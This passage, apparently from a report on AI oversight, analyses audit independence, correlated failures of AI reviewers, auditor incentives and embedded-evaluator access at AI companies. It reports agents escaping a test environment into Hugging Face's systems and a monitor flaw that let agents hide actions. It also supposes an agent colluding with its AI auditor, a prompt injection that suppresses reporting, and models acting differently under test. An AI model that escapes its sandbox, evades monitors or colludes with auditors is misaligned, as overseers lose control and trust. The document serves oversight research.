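Even a perfect attestation only identifies a monitor and doesn't show that it works. Phala's page offers attested access to an "uncensored" version of an open-weight model, and the proof is as valid as any other model's. An attested monitor may miss new kinds of misuse, or have a flaw that lets an attacker take control after start-up. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application vulnerabilities among the things this protection doesn't cover.

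*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system that also attests to behaviour, by checking whether an AI agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from the job that someone authorised. This would catch an approved agent that did something outside its job, but only if the limits were right and the system observed the action. A chip also can't attest that the six reviewers read the alerts. To check that, someone has to send harmful test requests through the live service and follow them to a reviewer's decision.

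## Grading how independent an audit is

Someone who tests live oversight may want it to pass, or may use a model with the same blind spots as the monitor. Official guidance rarely addresses both problems. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a UK government toolkit from September 2026 that recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't specify how independent they must be. A team could follow that advice by asking colleagues from another team to run a second copy of the monitor's model on logs that the operator can edit.

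Ghanem and Al-Bander propose scoring an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence.

| Score | Control of the auditor | Shared technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The system's own account of what it did |
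| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but the same tools, guardrails or hosting | Logs that the provider keeps and could rewrite |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a cloud provider in common | Signed records in a log with an outside witness |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component in common, a conventional program for the key checks and a separate route to the data | Records from attested hardware, which the provider can't fabricate beforehand |

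An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its scores. Even if a regulator appoints the auditor, the grade is 0 when the auditor runs the audited company's model on the system's own account of its actions. An auditor who can't find out which model the other side uses gets at most 1 for technology. The evidence score is the score of the weakest record the conclusion depends on. AI systems may collect evidence, but a named person with the authority to withhold the opinion must sign it.

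The rubric also applies when an AI agent is the auditor. A model that checks invoices written by another model from the same family scores 0 for technology, even if the two belong to different companies.

Suppose the invented company's internal audit team rereads a sample of customer calls with a second copy of the monitor's model, using the company's own log. The audit scores 1 for the team, 0 for the model and 1 for the log. Adding a witness to the log raises the log's score to 2, but the grade stays at 0 until the team uses a different model.

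### Why a second reviewer may add little

Reliability engineers have studied common-cause failures, in which several safeguards fail together for the same reason, for decades. A backup pump, for example, is no help if one flood stops both pumps. In a 1986 software experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that different people had written independently to one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Two AI reviewers from one model family may well fail together even more often, since they share components from the start.

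Ghanem and Al-Bander use an engineering measure called the beta factor, the share of a reviewer's misses that have a common cause. Suppose a reviewer checks a system with 10,000 faults and misses 1,000 of them, or 10%. If the beta factor is 90%, a second reviewer from the same model family would also miss 900 of those for the same reason. The other 100 are independent misses among the remaining 9,100 faults, a rate of 1.1%.

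The second reviewer looks at the 1,000 faults that the first one missed. It misses the same 900 and about one of the other 100, so it catches about 99, or 9.9%. A reviewer with the same 10% miss rate, but whose misses were independent of the first reviewer's, would have caught about 900.

An internal team may not report every fault its reviewer catches. If it reports 60% of them, 59 of the 1,000 missed faults, or 5.9%, become known.

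In symbols, let p be the miss rate and β the beta factor. The probability of a common-cause miss is γ = βp, which is 0.09 here. The ordinary miss rate is q = (p − γ)/(1 − γ), or 0.011. The probability that both reviewers miss a fault is therefore:

P(both miss) = γ + (1 − γ)q² = 0.0901

Dividing this by p gives the chance that the second reviewer misses a fault the first one missed, which is 90.1%. The same probability can be written using the correlation ρ between the two reviewers' misses. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂:

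P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each reviewer misses 10% of problems, the probability that both miss the same problem is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. This probability ranges from 1% when the misses are uncorrelated to 10% when they are perfectly correlated, in which case the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. A beta factor of 90% corresponds to a correlation of 0.89.

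Adding more reviewers from the same family doesn't help much. If there are k systems in total, including the original, the probability that all of them miss a fault is γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ, which quickly approaches γ as k grows. In the example, 900 of the 10,000 faults get past any number of reviewers from the same family, whereas a single independent reviewer would let through only 100.

Using different vendors reduces the problem without removing it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Guneet Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. They calculate that this implies a correlation of 0.44 and a beta factor of about 46%. An industrial safety standard gives a range of 0.5% to 5% for diverse programmable electronics.

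Taiko Toeda, who reran the calculations, found a weakness in the argument about large panels. The correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't show whether every reviewer would miss some faults or whether faults merely differ in how hard they are to find. With the correlation of 0.44, nine reviewers together would miss 4.64% of faults in the first case and 0.94% in the second. Even with three reviewers the figures would differ, at 4.65% and 3.20%, so an experiment could distinguish the two cases. Until somebody runs it, 4.6% is the most that could escape a large panel of this kind, and the true figure may be much lower.

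### What each kind of independence is worth

To compare different audits, Ghanem and Al-Bander imagine an AI agent that matches a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts. Four things go wrong:

- a supplier's note contains hidden instructions that stop the agent from reporting a problem
- someone submits an invoice twice with a different payee
- an operator later rewrites the agent's log
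- the agent secretly coordinates with the AI agent that audits it

The first two leave traces in an ordinary provider's log, but the last two can be found only with a tamper-evident log. For technology scores from 0 to 3, the calculation uses beta factors of 90%, 70%, 46% and 5%. For control scores from 0 to 3, it assumes the auditor reports 0%, 60%, 90% and 100% of what the AI reviewer catches. The table gives the share of missed faults an audit would catch and report. "Worst" means the fault the audit handles least well, which a deliberate attacker would choose.

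| Audit | Control, technology, evidence | Grade | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent assesses itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 3.0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, separate technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
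| Outside firm, different vendor, witnessed logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 56.9% | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, separate technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 83.7% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 93.0% | 85.9% |

Hiring outsiders does little if they use the same model. In the worst case, the outside firm in the third row finds 8.9%, while the internal team in the fourth row finds 51.6%. The regulator's auditor in the fifth row has excellent technology and no incentive to please anyone, but it can't detect that a log was rewritten because the evidence is gone.

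Suppose the invented company's monitor misses 100 harmful calls in a month, all of them in a witnessed log. Under the same assumptions, an internal team using a model from the monitor's family would report about six of them, and an outside firm using that model would report nine. With another vendor's model, the internal team would report 31 and the outside firm 46.

A change of operator can make an unchanged audit less independent. If that other vendor buys the company and rebuilds the monitor on its own model, the outside firm will report nine calls instead of 46, even though its staff, contract and methods are the same. The company should therefore rescore its audits after a sale and whenever it or the auditor changes models.

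Nobody has yet measured the beta factor for AI systems that audit each other. The 46% comes from AI judges scoring pieces of text, and the other beta factors and the reporting rates are assumptions. If the same-family beta factor is between 80% and 95% and an internal team reports 40% to 80% of what it catches, the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out faults that human auditors find themselves, so it can't predict how well a team that does its own testing would perform.

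The 5% beta factor for the top technology score is especially uncertain. A conventional program can detect a duplicate invoice but not hidden instructions. If separate technology does no better than a different vendor on the faults the program can't detect, the internal team's figure in the fourth row falls from 51.6% to 30.6%. The team still does better than the outside firm with the same model.

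### Whether the lowest score should count

The argument for using the lowest score is that an attacker needs only one weakness. A captured auditor will approve anything, a reviewer with the same blind spots will miss the same faults, and altered records can support any account of events. An average can be high even when one of the scores is low. After rescaling the scores and the worst-case results to a common range, Ghanem and Al-Bander found that the average overstated the protection in 92% of the 64 possible combinations of scores, while the lowest score overstated it in 27%.

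Multiplying the three scores together does better than taking the lowest score on some measures. It overstated protection less often (in 16% of combinations) and ranked audits slightly better, but it understated protection more often (34%, against 23% for the lowest score). Ghanem and Al-Bander prefer the lowest score partly because it is easy to read and shows which part of the audit is weakest.

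A deeper problem is that control and technology are scored on different scales, so a 2 for one isn't necessarily as good as a 2 for the other. In the table, the internal team with separate technology gets a grade of 1 and finds 51.6% in the worst case, while an outside firm with 2 for everything finds 45.8%. A buyer who insisted on a grade of 2 would reject the audit that does better in the worst case. Audits with a grade of 1 find between 0% and 51.6%, depending on their other scores.

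The grade also depends on which faults are on the list. None of the four requires attested records to catch, so an evidence score of 3 gives no better result than a 2. If the list included a provider that fabricates entries before any witness sees them, every audit with an evidence score of 2 or less would have a worst case of zero. The grade also doesn't account for false alarms. An auditor that flagged all of the invented company's 10 million daily calls would catch every fault but be useless, so Ghanem and Al-Bander also want auditors to publish their false-alarm rates once they have measured them.

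The requirement that auditors publish all three scores is the more useful part of the proposal. A buyer or regulator can use the separate scores to decide what to ask for next, whereas a single number encourages a pass mark that nobody has calibrated. It also matters who does the scoring. Certisyn, the verification firm, gave its own records 2 for control and 2 for evidence, but a self-assessment like this would itself score 0 for control.

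Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest replacing the assumptions with data by planting known faults in test agents and having AI auditors that share different amounts of technology look for them. This would give a beta factor for each kind of fault. It wouldn't show how often auditors report what they find, but another industry provides better evidence on that.

### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factories chose and paid their auditors. To prevent cheating, the rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory. Audit teams also had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could revoke it for false reports. Even so, factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly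 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
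2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000.

The researchers also had the same colleges re-check some of the factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers. The engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were in a narrow band just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low that they would look suspicious.

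Across all pollutants, auditors working under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this by about 80%. In other words, for every 100 violations the engineers found, auditors reported about 35 under the old rules and about 86 under the new ones.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors.

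The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the group under the old rules. Most of the fall came from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Part of the estimated difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and limiting the influence of their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

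Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, though, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. They also argue that the rules depend on each other, because a factory that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one, and without re-checks it could bribe the auditor it was given.

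### From factories to AI companies

The audit calculation assumes that auditors paid by the client report 90% of what they catch. The Gujarat figures suggest that this is too high. If the rate were 35%, as under Gujarat's old rules, the outside firm with separate technology and attested records would find 30% in the worst case instead of 77%. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since an auditor in Gujarat could fail to report a violation because nobody had measured it. But the gap is large enough that a company shouldn't treat the choice of who pays the auditor as a minor improvement to make last.

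AI auditors face a similar conflict of interest. Charities and AI companies fund them, and an evaluator who publishes an embarrassing result may lose access to the next model. A ban on paying for favourable results doesn't remove that worry. Regulators could instead pay auditors from a central fund, as in Gujarat, or from a levy on the whole industry. Insurers could also fund audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. There is little evidence about how well any of these would work for AI.

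Assigning AI auditors at random would be difficult. In Gujarat, the 42 audit firms that took part in the first year all took standard measurements of the same pollutants. At the start of 2026, probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI, many of them in organisations that specialise in a single risk. A random draw might send a specialist in biological weapons to examine a monitor designed to detect cyberattacks. Drawing at random from the auditors qualified in each subject would be more practical, but some subjects may have only two or three.

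A chimney's emissions are also easier to re-check than AI oversight, because the second team can measure the same pollutant in the same place and compare it with a legal limit. Some parts of AI oversight are almost as easy to check, such as whether a log contains a given call or how many alerts the reviewers read. Whether a model is safe enough to release is much harder to judge, and two competent auditors could honestly disagree. The re-checks should therefore concentrate on work that can be repeated.

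Suppose an auditor labels 500 of the invented company's calls as harmful or harmless, and a second auditor repeats 100 of them. Copying Gujarat's bonus would mean paying the first auditor more for matching the second. But if both use models from the same family, the bonus also rewards shared mistakes. The second auditor should use different technology, and whoever chooses the sample should include some calls already known to be harmful.

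Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming, so they could run their filters that day. An AI company could likewise add reviewers during an audit, and a model might behave better because it detects a test. Unannounced checks on ordinary traffic would help with both problems.

Finally, the factories had a reason to care about the reports, because the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. More honest reports wouldn't have the same effect on an AI company if nobody could act on them. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The experiment is still good evidence that experienced auditors will slant their reports if the client picks and pays them, even when the rules set severe penalties.

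### AI Assurance Levels

A proposal from January 2026 sorts audits of advanced AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level shows how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion and how much the auditor had to take on trust. An audit can reach a high level and still conclude that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | What the auditor does | What could still go unnoticed | Rough cost |
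|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system for a few weeks or months through its programming interface, and reads some internal documents | Gaps between the documents and actual practice, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, interviewing staff and checking that the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the sampled areas, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
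| AAL-3 | Works with the company for several years, with full access to its models and the right to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Checks continuously, using attested hardware, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that even well-funded experts haven't thought of | Several million dollars a year |

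An AAL-1 audit of the invented company could establish that the monitor catches standard attacks. An AAL-2 audit could also show that six reviewers spend 24 minutes on each alert. Neither could rule out a second, unmonitored copy of the model that the leadership was hiding, because auditors at both levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

The upper two levels are meant to withstand such deception. In January 2026 the proposal rated AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. To rule out a hidden copy, auditors need a full account of what the company's chips have been doing, and the methods for producing one are immature. They also need a way to inspect valuable models that prevents them from leaking the models and prevents the company from watching or influencing their tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried protected hardware for such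 inspections, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

The higher levels also face organisational obstacles. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor, and an oversight body must be able to inspect the audit. AAL-4 requires several teams with no shared dependencies, rewards for whistleblowers and destroying some chips to check for tampering. It would probably need government involvement, partly because the auditors might have to see national security information. The proposal recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. It suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

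Attested hardware is now fast enough for large models, but Ghanem and Al-Bander wrote in autumn 2026 that auditors with a control score of 3 "barely exist" and that mathematical proofs of which model produced a reply weren't ready for the largest models. The EU's AI Act will require an outside body to assess some high-risk systems, but this has been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act sets no standard for what technology an auditor may share with the system it audits.

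AALs and the three scores measure different things, so an audit report should give both. An auditor might have complete access to the invented company's logs but still get an evidence score of 1, because an engineer could have changed the entries last week. The report should also give the date and the conditions under which its conclusions expire. If the company passes an AAL-2 audit in January and a buyer cuts the review team from six to two in March, the January report will still describe six reviewers. Under AAL-3, a certificate lapses automatically when something important changes, and a new owner ought to count as an important change.

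## Access terms for outside evaluators in AI companies

An auditor outside an AI company mostly sees what the company chooses to send. In 2026 some companies began to let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its internal systems. An embedded evaluator can look up a monitor's threshold and ask an engineer why it changed. But the company issues the evaluator's pass and laptop, so whether the evaluator can report something the leadership wants to hide depends on the terms of access.

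Two pledges in September 2026 set a standard for outside evaluators' access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on all leading AI companies to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, he wanted them to check that companies follow their own safety practices and commitments, report incidents and assess the models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also promised "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

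The companies then tried to narrow the terms. Later that month, OpenAI published seven principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets.

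METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities, proposed its own terms in October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also wanted evaluators of unreleased models to have roughly the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

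### The terms that matter

Whether an evaluator can work against the leadership's wishes depends mainly on five things:

- who chooses the evaluators and pays them
- which systems and records they can open
- which staff they can talk to, and who has to approve the conversation
- who can delay, redact or stop publication
- who can end the arrangement, and how quickly

The third is easy to underestimate. Suppose the invented company's chief executive has secretly exempted a customer from the monitor, and three of the 46 people who work with the monitor (the forty engineers and six reviewers) know. An evaluator who interviews ten of the 46 at random has a 53% chance of meeting at least one of the three. If management picks the ten, it can reduce that chance to zero. If staff can approach the evaluator privately, random selection hardly matters, because only one of the three has to come forward.

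### Two reviews at OpenAI in the summer

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated. OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

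The team had more material than it could read and had to "heavily delegate" its analysis to AI agents, according to its report, which Mother Jones quoted. The researchers considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

In six days, three people working eight hours a day at 24 minutes per alert could review only 360 of the invented company's alerts, or three days' worth. They could give the rest to an AI agent, but if the agent ran on the company's own model, the review would score 0 for shared technology on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

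METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them, and the devices it lent them never left the building. The researchers found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor.

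The evaluators had enough access to find serious problems. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary ten weeks after the test ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose the redactions on their own. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's statement.

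### Anthropic's agreements with Accenture and METR

On 18 September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a plan for evaluators to watch models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

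According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work but said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The two firms also do other business together. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* describes a 2025 partnership to bring Claude, Anthropic's model, to Accenture's clients, with 30,000 people to be trained on it. Accenture also sells a security product that runs on Claude, and Anthropic agreed to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture that designs new products.

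More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter that day setting minimum conditions for independence. Under these conditions, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition because of its other business with Anthropic. If Anthropic's leaders disliked a finding, they could threaten that business without touching the evaluation contract. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also evaluate other AI developers. That makes it less dependent on Anthropic, but it also sells services with some of those developers.

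The agreement that Anthropic announced with METR on 15 October is much stronger. Six METR employees have desks, company laptops and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about architecture leaking because evaluators may also work for other companies. The six are therefore kept separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

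Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. In October METR was the only evaluator with these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

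METR funds this work itself and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it accepts nothing from AI companies or their executives.

One early sign of how METR uses its freedom to publish is a report it released in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. The report alarmed some people in the field, according to NPR. However, Anthropic had already published a figure on the same subject in September, so this wasn't a hard test of that freedom.

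### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. METR and Apollo Research look for misbehaviour by the models. Transluce examines OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model during training.

METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and it gets samples of the model's saved versions, its recorded behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring records. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still had no agreed scope.

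A team of six from Apollo will spend four months assessing whether training encouraged models to subvert their controls, whether tough tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it inside OpenAI, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

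*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, also quotes an unusual rule on Apollo's interviews. Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose the same rule applied at the invented company, and an engineer told an evaluator that a customer with 5% of the traffic bypasses the monitor. If the gateway numbers every call, the evaluator can find 500,000 numbers missing from the log each day and publish the finding without the company's help. If the engineer says instead that the chief executive ordered the exemption in a meeting, there may be no record to find, and the evaluator could then report only that the company had declined to confirm something.

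*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce works on site at OpenAI. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027 on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire's work is harder to call an audit because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve the models. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The work looks like contract work to thezvi, who also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

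### The critics, OpenAI's reply and the dismissals

The main complaint is that these terms give assessors less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, though such checks were a central part of Amodei's proposal.

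OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models.

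Companies have a good reason to limit access, since an evaluator who moves to a rival could take secrets along. But the lack of standards is a weak defence for restricting interviews and internal messages, because Anthropic gave METR far more access a month earlier, when standards were also lacking. Still, thezvi welcomes the pilots as a first step with credible partners, and METR's freedom to choose what to investigate within its training run is valuable.

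A list of approved interviewees also works only if the people on it feel safe to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. All three were safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, according to thezvi. OpenAI said it dismissed them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration.

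The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. An employee who answers an evaluator's question fully may well break a confidentiality rule, and outsiders can't tell whether that rule was reasonable or whether OpenAI would have enforced it in another case. Either way, colleagues who saw the dismissals have a reason to say less. All three former employees also criticised the November agreements for making it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

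### If the leadership turned against the evaluators

A company's leaders can lock evaluators out of the building whatever the contract says, so the useful way to compare access terms is by what the evaluators and the public would still have afterward.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face review | Six days on site | The team published its findings | The published report |
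| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitor test | Code, documents and some staff for three weeks | A summary that OpenAI could redact | The summary |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's under the September plan | In October, fewer rights than METR | Anything already published |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Narrow redactions, no veto | METR's funding and its right to publish what it has learned |
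| METR at OpenAI | Samples from one training run | After a disclosure period | METR's funding and its findings on that run |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and questions, and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of evidence | Its conclusions so far, and a statement of what OpenAI wouldn't confirm |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and staff for six weeks | Nothing on internal-only models | Its view of the tests it has seen |
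| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and training runs | Some findings | Anything already published |

METR's access terms at Anthropic are the most robust, because Anthropic's leadership can't stop METR's funding or veto its report. But the six evaluators use Anthropic's laptops, so they would probably lose their notes and copies of documents if their access ended. They would then have to write from memory, and the company could dispute every detail.

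Leaders who wanted to avoid a confrontation with Transluce or Apollo could wait for the pilot to end. A six-week pilot covers 12% of a year and a four-month pilot covers a third, and the company could then decline to renew the agreement without having refused any request. Leaders could also keep their activity outside the scope of the evaluation. A secret loyalty trained into a different model would not appear in the one run that METR examines. Transluce couldn't publish results about a model that OpenAI never released, and a small group planning to misuse AI might well prefer to use an unreleased model.

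### Clauses that would change the answer

The following clauses are a draft for the invented company. They borrow from Anthropic's terms for METR and from METR's October proposal.

1. The agreement lasts three years. The company can end it early only if an arbitrator finds a serious breach, and access continues until the arbitrator decides.
2. An industry fund chooses and pays the evaluators. The company pays its share for all three years in advance. It can object to an individual because of a conflict of interest or a specific security concern, and the arbitrator settles any dispute.
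3. The evaluators can read every setting, log and approval in the oversight infrastructure without asking. They send an outside witness a hash of each document they rely on, and the arbitrator keeps an encrypted copy.
4. Any employee can talk to the evaluators privately, without telling the company, about anything except customer data and the model's weights. The company tells the evaluators within a day if it dismisses anyone who works on oversight.
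5. The evaluators record each request that the company refuses or doesn't answer within five working days. They can tell a named outside body about a refusal on the same day, and they publish the total every month.
6. The company has 14 days to request redactions in listed categories. The evaluators then publish, and they can say how many redactions the company requested and whether they agree with them.
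7. If the evaluators lose access for more than 24 hours, they publish a notice saying so.

Suppose a new chief executive raises the monitor's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, which cuts alerts from 120 a day to 50, and refuses the evaluators access to the settings. Under terms like Apollo's, the public might learn of this only from a report at the end of four months, which would list it as a question the evaluators couldn't assess. By then the monitor would have raised about 8,400 fewer alerts than under the old threshold. With clause 5, the outside body learns of the refusal on the day it happens, when the shortfall is about 70 alerts, and under clause 7 the refusal becomes public a day later. The clauses meet the earlier requirement that people outside the company find out within a day, but they don't restore the old threshold.

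The monthly total of refused requests is useful even if each refusal has a plausible excuse. If the evaluators make 40 requests a month and the company normally refuses about four, chance alone would move that number by around two. Fifteen refusals in the month after a takeover would need an explanation. The evaluators could publish the total without revealing any secrets.

Clause 2 would have prevented Anthropic from paying Accenture directly, and Gujarat's experience with factory audits is a good reason to prevent such payments. The clause doesn't stop an AI company from buying its evaluator, as OpenAI reportedly considered doing with Goodfire, so the fund should replace any evaluator that the company or its main investors acquire. Whether a buyer of the AI company has to honour the agreement depends on the law and corporate structure.

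Companies would probably resist clause 4 most, because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Reuters' sources described this problem in the October talks. Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one involving a stolen key for public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Company laptops and walled-off teams reduce this risk without giving management control over who talks to whom. Model architecture could stay off limits by default, as it does at Anthropic, if the arbitrator can grant access when an evaluator shows that a finding depends on it.

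## Binding successors through law, contracts and corporate structure

An agreement with outside evaluators offers little protection if the next owner can drop it. Quorums, witnesses and keyservers have the same weakness, because new leaders can rewrite the company's procedures on their first day unless something beyond their control stops them. The table lists the main instruments that could do so, roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

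| Instrument | Who can lawfully undo it | How quickly | Does it bind a buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
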